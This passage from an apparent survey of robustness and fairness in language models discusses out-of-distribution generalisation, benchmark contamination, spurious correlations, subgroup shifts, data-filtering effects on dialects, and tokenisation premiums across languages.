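Researchers often test robustness on a single unfamiliar dataset and treat a good score as evidence that the model has learnt the task properly. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined that inference using two families of open models, OPT (2022, up to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (2024, up to 32 billion). The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned each model on 32 to 128 examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI, and measured accuracy on that dataset and seven others at many points during fine-tuning.

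The table gives the results for the largest model of each family after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test set | OPT 30B (% right) | OLMo2 32B (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
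| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

A tester who used only SciTail would conclude that OPT is much more robust than the other model, but using only PAWS would lead to the opposite conclusion.

Such a table cannot settle whether robustness on one test goes with robustness on another. As fine-tuning proceeds, a model gets better at the task, and its scores on most datasets rise together. Two scores that both rise will correlate strongly even if they have nothing else in common. Boglioni and colleagues therefore remove the effect of familiar performance first. For each unfamiliar dataset A, they fit a curve f_A that predicts the model's score on A from its familiar score at the same moment t. They then take the residual, the amount by which the real score differs from the prediction:

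e_A(t) = score on A at t − f_A(familiar score at t)

The partial correlation between datasets A and B is the ordinary correlation between their residuals, e_A and e_B, across all the times the model was measured. Suppose the score on familiar text predicts 70% on A and 60% on B at one of these times, but the model scores 74% and 57%. The residuals are then +4 and −3 percentage points. If the residuals consistently have opposite signs, the partial correlation is negative, even if both scores have risen since the start.

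The partial correlations between datasets followed no general pattern. Some pairs had strongly positive correlations, others had negative ones, and the same pair could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. The correlations did not become stronger in larger models, and fine-tuning on SNLI rather than MNLI made no consistent difference.

The residuals are similar to effective robustness, since both measure how far a model's score on unfamiliar text is from what its score on familiar text predicts. If the residuals do not agree across datasets, a model that lies above the line on one test may lie below it on another, and a single test cannot establish that a model is robust. This is compatible with the line that Awadalla and colleagues found, because averaging each model's scores over 15 datasets, as they did, evens out such differences.

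The study covers one task and no model above 32 billion parameters, and it tracks fluctuations within training runs instead of comparing many finished models. The researchers could not establish whether the pretraining data for OPT and OLMo2 included the test sets. Still, the study gives testers good reason to use several unfamiliar datasets and report the score on each.

### Estimating performance when part of the shift is invisible

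Developers often have only unlabelled text from the new setting. The usual remedy is to reweight the labelled examples from the old setting until their mix matches the new one, as in the weighted comparison of groups that Pfohl and colleagues suggest. But the weights can only reflect differences captured by the model's numerical representation of the text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) studies what happens when other differences matter too. These may involve information that isn't in the text, such as who wrote it, or information in the text that is lost when the model turns words into numbers.

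Their method assumes that the model's expected loss is the same in both settings for cases with the same values for every relevant variable, including hidden ones. This rules out concept shift, such as a changed medical guideline. The method also assumes that any case that can occur in the new setting could have occurred in the old one, which rules out entirely new content.

Under these assumptions, hidden variables can push the true loss above the reweighted estimate by only a limited amount:

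worst-case loss = reweighted estimate + S · σ · ν

The data determine σ and ν. σ is the typical error in predicting the model's loss from visible features, and ν grows as the two settings look more different. S is the strength of the hidden variables, which combines how much they would improve the prediction of the loss, how much they would change the weights, and how closely those two effects are related. Nobody can compute S without seeing the hidden variables, so the user has to assume a plausible value, for example by hiding some known features and measuring their strength.

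With a reweighted error rate of 20%, σ = 0.4 and ν = 1.2, the worst-case error rate is 20% if S is 0 and 32% if S is 0.25. The bound gives developers a worst case for an assumed strength of hidden differences, but it doesn't measure their actual strength.

The main experiment tested GPT-4.1 (2025) on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on two altered versions of it. One version changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the reasoning that a problem requires. The ordinary reweighted estimate was too optimistic for both versions, especially the one that changes the reasoning. As Lin and colleagues increased S, the bound eventually matched the true performance. They needed the correct answers to find this value of S, so the experiment shows that a suitable value exists, but not that a developer would have chosen it in advance.

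They also trained simple models to minimise the worst case instead of the reweighted estimate. On sentences rated for emotional tone, where the writer's intention was hidden, accuracy in the new setting improved most at S ≈ 0.8. On hate speech from two social media sites, the best value was about 0.06. In both cases, making training more cautious by raising S eventually worsened performance.

### Recent models on reworded and recent inputs

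Rewording a question is a mild shift, since the correct answer stays the same, and it now often has little effect on average accuracy. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1 correctly answered 38.3% of the questions in SimpleQA, a difficult test of facts, in their original wording and 37.4% after paraphrasing. But whether the model answers a particular question correctly still depends partly on phrasing. On another question set in the same study, a paraphrase turned 4.4% of GPT-4.1's right answers into wrong ones and 12.5% of its wrong answers into right ones.

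Rewordings chosen to cause errors lower accuracy more than ordinary rewordings do. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses a model to generate paraphrases that test for factual errors. On questions that GPT-5 (2025) had first answered correctly, it got 4% to 10% wrong when given a single paraphrase, depending on the dataset and the generator. When a question counted as wrong if any of several paraphrases led to an error, the rate was 12% to 26%. Both figures overstate the effect of wording, because a test that starts from correct answers can only find losses, and a model that sometimes varies its answer will get some wrong even when the question stays the same.

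Wording made little difference to a different kind of failure in *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how chatbots use stored memories about a user. Paraphrasing 50 samples changed the rate at which memories from one area of life leaked into another from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet (2025) and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro (2025). The change for Gemini 3 Pro amounts to four cases. These failures have a cause other than phrasing, so rewording the question would not be an effective way to avoid them. Tests of medical questions, where one changed answer can do serious harm, need separate treatment.

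Recent text is another kind of unfamiliar input. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a set of data science programming tasks, compares problems that programmers posted online before and after June 2024. GPT-5.4 (2026) solved 67.6% of the older tasks and 60.4% of the newer ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) solved 61.4% and 60.4%. There were only 96 newer tasks, so chance could explain either drop, and both models may well have trained on text from after June 2024. Such overlap with training data is less likely for the newer text in *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests understanding of online discussions from early 2026 and from 2008 to 2018. Six leading commercial models scored 1.9 points higher on the newer discussions. However, the two sets came from different websites, so a difference in difficulty could hide an effect of age.

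Scores drop more when a small change alters what the task requires. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated an experiment from MaxxBench, which modifies the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) succeeded in 83.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 68.0% at the modified ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (2026) fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The authors interpret this as overfitting to familiar tasks, though the modified tasks may also be somewhat harder. The original tasks come from DeepSWE. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, DeepSWE's tasks are newly written to limit the chance that models have trained on them.

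Testers invented most of these changes. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) argues for studying the shifts that occur naturally in users' prompts after a model's release, which would give a better estimate of how much performance drops in actual use.

### Tests that models have already seen

All these comparisons assume that a score reflects what a model can do with a new problem. If the test questions and answers were in its training data, the score partly measures memory. Researchers call this contamination, and it can distort a robustness test in either direction. Suppose a model can solve 70% of problems of a certain kind, familiar or not, but has memorised the answers to half of the original test. It will score

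50% + 0.5 × 70% = 85%

on the original and 70% on a fresh version. The 15-point drop looks like fragility, though the model handles new problems equally well in both versions. If it has memorised the supposedly unfamiliar test instead, a real weakness disappears from view. Lin and colleagues chose MATH partly because they expected GPT-4.1 to have trained on it, so the drop on the altered versions probably mixes memory with difficulty.

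Some current models show direct evidence of contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models (models that have only been pretrained) by letting them continue writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (2026) reproduced other questions and answers from the same test that were not in its input. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base (2026) reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 1% of GSM8K.

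The researchers then recalculated every score with the reproduced questions marked wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, from first place among the four to last, while DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points. These recalculated scores don't estimate ability. On HumanEval, ERNIE dropped from 100 to 3.7, the highest score possible with 96.3% of the questions marked wrong, but it might have solved many of those questions without having seen them. The exact-match rule also misses questions that a model remembers only in part.

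Checking whether commercial models have trained on test questions is harder because their training data are undisclosed. One method is to hide an answer option from a multiple-choice question and have the model fill it in. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that leading commercial models restore missing options from MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, far more often than expected by chance. But *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) finds that tests based on completing partial questions produce both false positives and false negatives. Models can complete some predictable text they have never seen, and a short stage of further training can hide real contamination.

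Recalling a memorised answer also differs from solving a problem. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added MATH test problems to the training data of small models with up to 344 million parameters. The resulting gains were brittle and depended on the length of the solution and how randomly the model chose its words. In much larger models, memory and reasoning may interact in ways that such an experiment cannot reveal.

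Contamination can also distort comparisons between groups. If a model has memorised a standard English benchmark but was never trained on the dialect version or the translation, part of the measured gap comes from memorising the English answers.

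## Why can a model be accurate on average and fail on some groups?

Training a model to minimize average loss can make it fail a small group, because failing that group can lower the average loss. Suppose a model must choose between two equally common answers and has two kinds of information. One is a cue, such as a particular word, that matches the right answer in 95% of training cases. The other is the real evidence, which leads the model to the right answer 85% of the time, whether or not the cue matches. The cue is right for a large group of cases and wrong for a small group.

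| Model relies on | Large group, 95% of cases (% right) | Small group, 5% of cases (% right) | Average (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| The evidence | 85 | 85 | 85 |

Training favours the cue because relying on it causes errors in 5% of cases, compared with 15% for the evidence. Combining the two does not help the small group. The cue is right and the evidence wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of cases, while the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. The cue is therefore right in 77% of disagreements, so even a model that weighs both perfectly will always give the cue's answer.

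A model that relies on the cue would also score about 95% on a random test sample from the same source. The cue becomes the worse choice only when the small group makes up more than 15% of the inputs the model receives in use. More training data in the same proportions would not make the evidence the better choice unless the model learned to read it with more than 95% accuracy.

This link between cue and answer is a spurious correlation. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset with almost the same proportions. In its training images, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. After one pass through the training images, a standard classifier of the time classified 93.8% of test images correctly on average, but only 6.7% of those in the worst group. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation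 for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists known cues in other fields, including rare words in text and clinical rules of thumb in medical data. A person's sex or race can also act as a cue.

### Negation words and the generalisation gap

The language experiment by Sagawa and colleagues used sentence pairs from MultiNLI (MNLI), in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote many of these sentences, and the contradictions contain the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" unusually often. A model that treats these words as a sign of contradiction will usually be right, but it may misjudge a pair such as "All the guests left before midnight" and "Nobody stayed until morning", where the second sentence follows from the first.

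The researchers divided the pairs into six groups by answer and by whether the second sentence contained a negation word. The smallest group, in which the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, or 0.7%. They then fine-tuned BERT (2018) with average-loss training, once for 20 passes through the data and once for the usual three.

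| Passes through the data | Training, average (% right) | Training, worst group (% right) | Test, average (% right) | Test, worst group (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 65.7 |
| 3 | 91.5 | 78.6 | 82.8 | 66.0 |

After 20 passes over the training data, BERT fitted every group's training examples almost perfectly, so its failure on some groups came from the generalisation gap, the drop in accuracy from training examples to new ones. That drop was about 17 points on average and 34 points for the group with the lowest test accuracy.

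The worked example has no such gap, because a model that uses only the cue fails the small group in training as well. BERT has over 100 million adjustable parameters, enough to fit the exceptions one by one. It probably learnt the negation rule for most pairs and memorised details of the pairs that break it. Those details don't help with a new exception, so BERT applies the negation rule to it.

When a model fits its training examples almost perfectly, training accuracy doesn't reveal the gap between groups, even if a developer checks each group separately. Giving the worst group more weight changes little, because its training loss is already close to zero. Group DRO, which minimises the worst group's training loss, therefore also needs limits on how closely the model fits the data.

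With three passes, the worst group already did poorly in training, scoring 78.6%. If the same group was worst in training and test, its generalisation gap shrank from 34 points to 13, but its test accuracy hardly changed. Stopping early therefore didn't fix the failure, though more of it now came from a poor fit to the training data and less from poor generalisation.

BERT cannot be relying only on negation words, because its accuracy on its worst group was 65.7%, well above the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. Some of the difference between groups may also come from harder sentence pairs, but difficulty can't explain all of it, because group DRO with early stopping raised the worst group's accuracy without new data.

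Image classifiers showed the same pattern in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). They often reached perfect training accuracy on minority groups by overfitting, then did badly on new images from those groups. The problem was worst with simple cues, such as background brightness, which models relied on almost exclusively.

### Cues in more recent models

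Newer and larger systems than BERT still pick up cues of this kind. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images, using 124 spurious patterns from real examples, and found that even the best models often relied on them. Further training on artificial examples helped with patterns the models had not seen, but lowered their overall performance.

A spurious correlation can also affect how a model works without changing its answers much. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents, which can call outside tools, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for correct final answers. Web search helps with the factual questions, and running Python code helps with the mathematics. In each run, the researchers attached one irrelevant tag to every factual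 question, then gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the tag.

After training with a tag that looked like a web index reference, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of school mathematics problems with the tag and on 0.9% of the same problems without it. Its accuracy was nearly the same, 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without. A test that checked only final answers would have shown little evidence of the difference in web searches.

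The researchers also tried the reverse, attaching code-like tags to all the mathematics problems. The imbalance in the data was identical, but these tags had little effect on how often the agent ran Python on factual questions. During training, accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics had stayed between 45% and 50%. The researchers infer that the agent links a cue to a tool only once it has learnt to use that tool well. This is plausible, since training can reinforce the link only if using the tool earns rewards. However, two tasks and two tools are a narrow basis for a general rule. The wording of the tag also mattered, since code-like tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

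### Four types of subpopulation shift

Spurious correlation is one of four basic types of subpopulation shift in *Change is Hard*, where Yang and colleagues treat an input x as a combination of core features, which carry the real evidence for the answer y, and attributes a, such as a dialect or the presence of a negation word. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of an answer into three factors:

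P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] · [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] · P(y)

The three factors are the evidence, the influence of the attribute, and how common the answer is. The evidence stays the same between training and use. Each type of shift distorts one of the other two factors, or leaves the model without data for estimating the attribute's influence.

For instance, suppose the evidence in a sentence pair makes a contradiction 30% likely. Suppose also that, among similar pairs in training, a negation word occurs in 30% of contradictions and 5% of pairs with other answers. The word then occurs in 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 5% = 12.5% of similar pairs overall, so the attribute factor is 30 / 12.5 = 2.4, which raises the model's estimate from 30% to 72%. If the word has no connection with the answer in the new setting, the estimate should stay at 30%.

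The table illustrates the types with a hypothetical model that sorts patients' messages into urgent and not urgent.

| Type | Feature of the training data | Example in patients' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with one answer, but not in use | Most urgent messages contain a nurse's abbreviation, because a nurse forwarded them |
| Attribute imbalance | An attribute is rare, whatever the answer | Only 2% of messages are in a dialect, with the usual share of urgent cases |
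| Class imbalance | One answer is rare | Only one message in 200 is urgent |
| Attribute generalisation | An attribute is absent | No message comes from a pregnant patient |

Because of the spurious correlation, the model may miss an emergency when a patient writes directly, without the abbreviation. Attribute imbalance makes it less confident in the right answer for people who write in dialect, and class imbalance makes it more likely to predict "not urgent" for everyone. For pregnant patients, it can rely only on evidence learnt from other patients, which may be misleading if the same symptom means something different in pregnancy.

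Real datasets often combine several types of shift, and a dataset's classification depends on how one measures the shift. Yang and colleagues list CivilComments under both attribute and class imbalance, and they list a set of hospital notes used to predict death under class imbalance. They list MultiNLI under attribute imbalance, although it is a standard example of spurious correlation. They measure spurious correlation by how much the attribute reveals about the answer across the whole dataset. Most MultiNLI pairs contain no negation word, so this measure is probably low even though negation words are highly informative where they occur. The type of shift matters in practice because the training methods they tested helped with some types and not others.

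### Too few examples, wrong labels and missing information

A model can also do badly on a group without a misleading cue. The group may have too few examples, less reliable labels, or inputs that reveal less about the answer. More data can fix a shortage of examples and average out random labelling errors, but it cannot correct annotators' consistent mistakes or supply information that the inputs lack.

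Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the expected error in each group into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Variance is the error that arises because the model depends on which examples were in its training sample. It is usually larger for a group with few examples. Bias is the error that arises when a model is too inflexible to fit the group's pattern, like a straight line fitted to a curve. A more flexible model can reduce it. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the same inputs. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in variance, bias and noise.

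As a group's number of training examples n grows, its error typically follows a curve of the form

error(n) = α · n^(−β) + δ

Here α and β determine how large the reducible part is and how fast it shrinks, and δ is the error that remains with unlimited data. Take α = 2 and β = 0.5, and suppose that group A has 40,000 examples and group B has 400. If δ is 5% for both, the errors are

A: 2 / √40,000 + 5% = 1% + 5% = 6%

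B: 2 / √400 + 5% = 10% + 5% = 15%

Collecting 40,000 examples from group B would close the gap, though with diminishing returns, since halving the reducible part of the error takes four times as many examples. But if δ, the irreducible part, is 12% for group B, its error starts at 22% and falls only to 13% with 40,000 examples. More data of the same kind would not close the remaining seven-point gap.

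A developer can look for this difference by training on increasingly large samples and plotting each group's error. Chen and colleagues warn that δ is often hard to estimate, because the reducible part tends to make up most of the error at practical sample sizes. The developer may therefore be unable to tell whether a small group's error will level off at 5% or 12%.

Random labelling errors do more harm to small groups because there are fewer similar examples to outweigh a wrong label. If each label is right 80% of the time, the majority label among three similar examples is right about 90% of the time, and among eleven about 99%. An image experiment in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) is consistent with this. It used training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels, on data where one group made up 30% of the examples. Calibration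 (the match between a model's stated probabilities and actual frequencies) held up for the larger group while fewer than a quarter of the labels were wrong, but was sensitive to even low rates of error for the smaller group.

Adding more labels from the same annotators does not fix consistent labeling errors. If annotators regularly mistake friendly remarks in a dialect for insults, more of their labels will reinforce the same mistake in the model. The remedy is better labels, for example from people who speak the dialect. The test set also has to include these better labels, because otherwise the model's mistakes will count as correct.

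Missing information is the hardest of these causes to remove. For example, a written symptom form may ask about the typical signs of a heart attack in one group but leave out those more common in another. Two patients in the second group could give identical answers when only one is having a heart attack, and no model could tell them apart. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, equal error rates require either additional information or a model that is worse than the best possible one. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise the second option as levelling down. It is better to ask for the missing details. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) similarly distinguishes gaps inherent in the data from gaps that come from not knowing the best fair model. Better methods can reduce the second kind.

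Inputs need not be worse for one group for missing information to create a gap. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, show that equal noise in everyone's inputs is enough, even with infinite data. Suppose that a model estimates the severity of an illness from 0 to 100. Group A supplies 90% of patients and has an average severity of 40, and group B has an average of 60, so the overall average is 42. Everyone describes their symptoms equally vaguely. The best linear rule then moves each estimate towards the overall average, say by half the distance. The average estimates are

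A: 42 + 0.5 × (40 − 42) = 41

B: 42 + 0.5 × (60 − 42) = 51

On average, the model overestimates severity by 1 point in group A and underestimates it by 9 points in group B. Training on more patients would not change the model's rule, because it is already the best linear rule on average across all patients. In this example, including each patient's group as an input would remove the average error within each group, because the model could shift its estimates towards that group's average. On three real datasets, Khani and Liang found that input noise widened the gaps between groups only where the groups had different distributions.

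### When balancing the groups matters

Scarcity does not fully explain these failures. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of giving a group a larger share of the training data varies widely. They trained models on chest X-rays, skin images, handwritten digits and CivilComments, then fine-tuned each model on a fixed number of examples while changing one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Including examples of some groups, such as older patients in the X-ray data, hardly affected performance on them, while performance on other groups clearly improved as their share grew.

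The researchers first checked three common explanations: that balancing helps most when a group is rare, when the model is inaccurate on it, or when its correct answers are unevenly distributed. None held consistently across the datasets. They then proposed that the effect of balancing depends on how far apart the groups' representations are. A representation is the list of numbers that a neural network produces from an input before its last layer chooses an answer. If two groups have similar representations, examples from one also teach the model about the other. If the representations are far apart, each group needs its own examples.

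They measure separation by the total variation distance, which compares inputs that have the same correct answer. It is the largest possible difference between the groups in the probability that a representation falls in any given region, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Their theorem compares two models that use the same representations but whose last layers learnt from different mixes of groups. If the distance is at most ε, then for every group

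change in group accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

With ε = 0.05 and no change in overall accuracy, changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most 10 points. Because the theorem gives only an upper bound, it implies that balancing has little effect when separation is low, but not that balancing helps when separation is high. In practice, the researchers calculated the distance for each number in the representation separately and averaged the results. This average can be smaller than the distance for the whole representation, so a bound calculated from it may not hold.

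The digit experiment is the cleanest evidence for the account. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones, and the researchers grouped the images in two ways, by colour (red or green) and by digit value (low or high). They made the groups equal in size, initial accuracy and share of odd digits, which ruled out the three common explanations. Separation by digit value was about twice the separation by colour. As predicted, accuracy fell sharply when low or high digits became scarce in the fine-tuning data, while changing the mix of colours made almost no difference.

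Separation also correlated with sensitivity to balance in the X-rays, skin images and comments. The comments are the only text among the four datasets, and the rival explanations also fit them well. The table gives the results when the researchers fine-tuned all of BERT. The last column is the estimated gain in class-balanced accuracy as a group's share rises from 0% to 100%, averaged over the two groups in each comparison.

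| Comments grouped by | Smaller group (% of comments) | Toxic comments, not mentioned / mentioned (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of sexual orientation | 3 | 11 / 26 | 9.4 |
| Mention of race | 9 | 10 / 26 | 3.7 |
| Mention of religion | 16 | 11 / 13 | 3.1 |
| Mention of gender | 20 | 10 / 15 | 2.3 |
| Year, before or after 2017 | 24 | 11 / 11 | 1.3 |
| Random split | 50 | 11 / 11 | 0.8 |

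For the last two rows, the toxicity figures compare the two halves of the split. The gain rises steadily as the smaller group becomes rarer, and it is largest for the two topics with the most toxic comments. On this dataset, the study also found that sensitivity to balance correlated strongly with two of the rival explanations, with a correlation of 0.95 in absolute value for uneven answers and 0.93 for low initial accuracy. These figures rest on six pairs of groups, so they cannot establish which explanation is right, and neither can the correlation with separation.

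Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of total variation distance tends to be too high when a group has few examples. If the test set has the same proportions as the whole dataset, it contains only about 95 toxic comments that mention sexual orientation, so some of that group's apparent separation may be due to its small size. Two other distance measures gave similar correlations.

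To test whether separation makes group accuracy sensitive to balance, the researchers trained an X-ray model with a penalty for keeping groups apart. Measured separation fell by 13%, and the effect of balance on group accuracy fell from 1 point to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. The penalty may have removed useful medical information along with the differences between groups, so the result is only weak evidence that separation causes the sensitivity.

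The account is more useful for deciding where extra data might help. Two large X-ray models separated images most strongly by type, such as frontal and side views. Balancing the data by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. Developers could measure the separation between dialects or languages in the same way before paying for new text. Alloula and colleagues leave that application to future work, and none of their experiments involved a general-purpose language model.

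## Which steps in building a language model put some groups at a disadvantage?

Before releasing a general-purpose language model, developers collect text, filter it, split it into tokens, pretrain the model, train it further on instructions and preferences, and often compress it. Any of these steps can make the model worse for a particular group, but controlled experiments, which change one step and hold the rest fixed, exist mainly for tokenisation and compression. For other steps, researchers have only correlations, or conjectures about how a measured difference in the data affects the finished model.

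### Collecting text

Most pretraining text comes from the web, where some languages have far more text than others. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) sorted 101 languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Seven languages had more than 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments) each, while 36 had 10 million or fewer.

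A dialect can be just as scarce in training data, even when its language is well represented. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open text collections for African-American English, which they call African American Language. Their classifier labelled 0.07% of documents in C4 (2020) as written in the dialect, and 0.03% in FineWeb (2024). In other recent collections, the share ranged from 0.01% in DCLM-Baseline (2024) to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2 (2024), so it has not clearly risen or fallen since C4.

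These percentages are rough. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked a sample of the C4 documents the classifier had picked out, and found that most had no features of the dialect. Many of these were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Among the texts in the filtered version of C4 that did have such features, the annotators thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. A model trained on this material therefore has few examples of the dialect to learn from, and may learn a distorted version of it.

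### Filtering for quality and offensiveness

Developers discard much of the text they collect. A common quality filter is a classifier trained to distinguish random web pages from a reference collection, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users have linked to. The classifier scores each new page by its resemblance to the reference collection, and developers keep the pages with high scores.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to study whose writing such filters remove. They ran ten quality and language filters from earlier model development on a page from each site. Discarding the tenth of pages that scored lowest on a copy of GPT-3's filter (2020) removed 33% of pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents. Pages by news correspondents and game developers were among the most likely to score in the top tenth.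 All five filters based on reference text gave slightly lower scores, on average, to pages linked to less prestigious occupations. Lucy and colleagues also cite an earlier study of school newspapers, in which GPT-3's filter favoured text from wealthier, more educated and urban areas.

Some results did not fit the expectation that filters favour the powerful. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals' pages over those of organisations, and a country's economic output was not significantly related to its scores. Topic mattered more than most other characteristics.

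Filters that identify English were more uneven across regions. One, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. This is partly because many Asian sites sell products, and lists of product names do not look like English prose. But pages from Asia still had the lowest scores after the researchers adjusted for topic and length. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and some contained English that the filter misidentified because of local names.

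Deas and colleagues compared how 16 automated filters scored web pages in African-American English and in what they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the pages in African-American English. But those pages were about a third shorter on average, and Lucy and colleagues found that most quality filters give longer pages higher scores, so some of the difference may come from length or genre.

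Blocklists are cruder, because they remove a page for containing a listed word, whatever the word means there. Deas and colleagues publish document counts for C4 with and without its blocklist. Based on these counts, the list removed about 8% of all documents, but 37% of those that their classifier labelled African-American English (447,032 before and 280,604 after). As its makers intended, the list also removed many texts that the annotators considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to produce. But the annotators judged that about a quarter of the remaining dialect texts reinforced stereotypes, although they agreed with each other very little on this question.

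If a word list used to filter out pages includes a word that a group uses for itself, the filter will also remove harmless pages about that group. Filters that don't use word lists can also exclude some groups more than others. Lucy and colleagues cite a study in which an automated filter for image and caption data excluded LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates.

Stricter filtering seems to have made the shortage worse in some newer data. Using their classifier, Deas and colleagues found African-American English in 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu (2024), a version of FineWeb limited to educational pages. That is about a thirtieth of its share in FineWeb.

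The researchers measured the removal rates directly, by running the filters and counting the pages removed. Neither study trained models with and without those pages, so it is still a conjecture that removing them makes the finished model worse for the people concerned. The conjecture is reasonable for groups whose text differs from everyone else's, because having few examples of such text leads to larger errors. It is weaker for home inspectors, whose English is much like that of other professionals.

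### Splitting text into tokens

A language model receives text as tokens. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into these tokens using a fixed vocabulary, usually of between 30,000 and 260,000 entries. The most common method for building the vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats. In "she shakes shoes", "s" and "h" appear together three times, so "sh" becomes the first new token.

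If the sample is mostly English, most merges produce English words and fragments. Text in a poorly covered language stays in small pieces, and a character with no token of its own may take up to four tokens, one for each byte that computers use to store it. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) lists token counts for a greeting in 20 languages. GPT-4 (2023) used the older tokeniser in the table. The table shows only the first sentence of the greeting, but the counts cover all of it.

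| Language | How the greeting begins | Tokens, older tokeniser | Tokens, GPT-4o (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Hello, my name is GPT-4o | 27 | 24 |
| Gujarati | હેલો, મારું નામ જીપીટી-4o છે | 145 | 33 |

The Gujarati version took 5.4 times as many tokens as the English one with the older tokeniser and 1.4 times as many with the new one. This ratio is called the token premium. A single greeting chosen by the developer is weak evidence, but larger tests also show the improvement. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) tested 997 translated sentences and found that the premium for Bengali fell from 5.89 with the GPT-4 tokeniser to 1.72 with GPT-4o's. For Shan, a language of Myanmar, it fell from 15.33 to 8.10, which is still very high.

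Current tokenisers differ widely in how many more tokens they use for other languages than for English. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) counted tokens in professional translations of the same news articles. His company has built its own French tokeniser, but he checked his counts for other tokenisers against their official versions. The table shows token counts for five of them relative to English, which is set at 1.

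| Language | GPT-5 family | Gemma 3 | DeepSeek V3 and V4 | Qwen3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.40 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 2.90 | 4.56 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.46 | 6.27 | 14.32 |

Non-Latin scripts have the highest premiums, but script alone does not explain them. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* by Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), Yoruba had a premium of 2.37 with GPT-4o's tokeniser, higher than Bengali or Tamil, even though it uses Latin letters. The likely reason is its many accents and dots. The Yoruba text was a machine translation, so the exact figure is uncertain.

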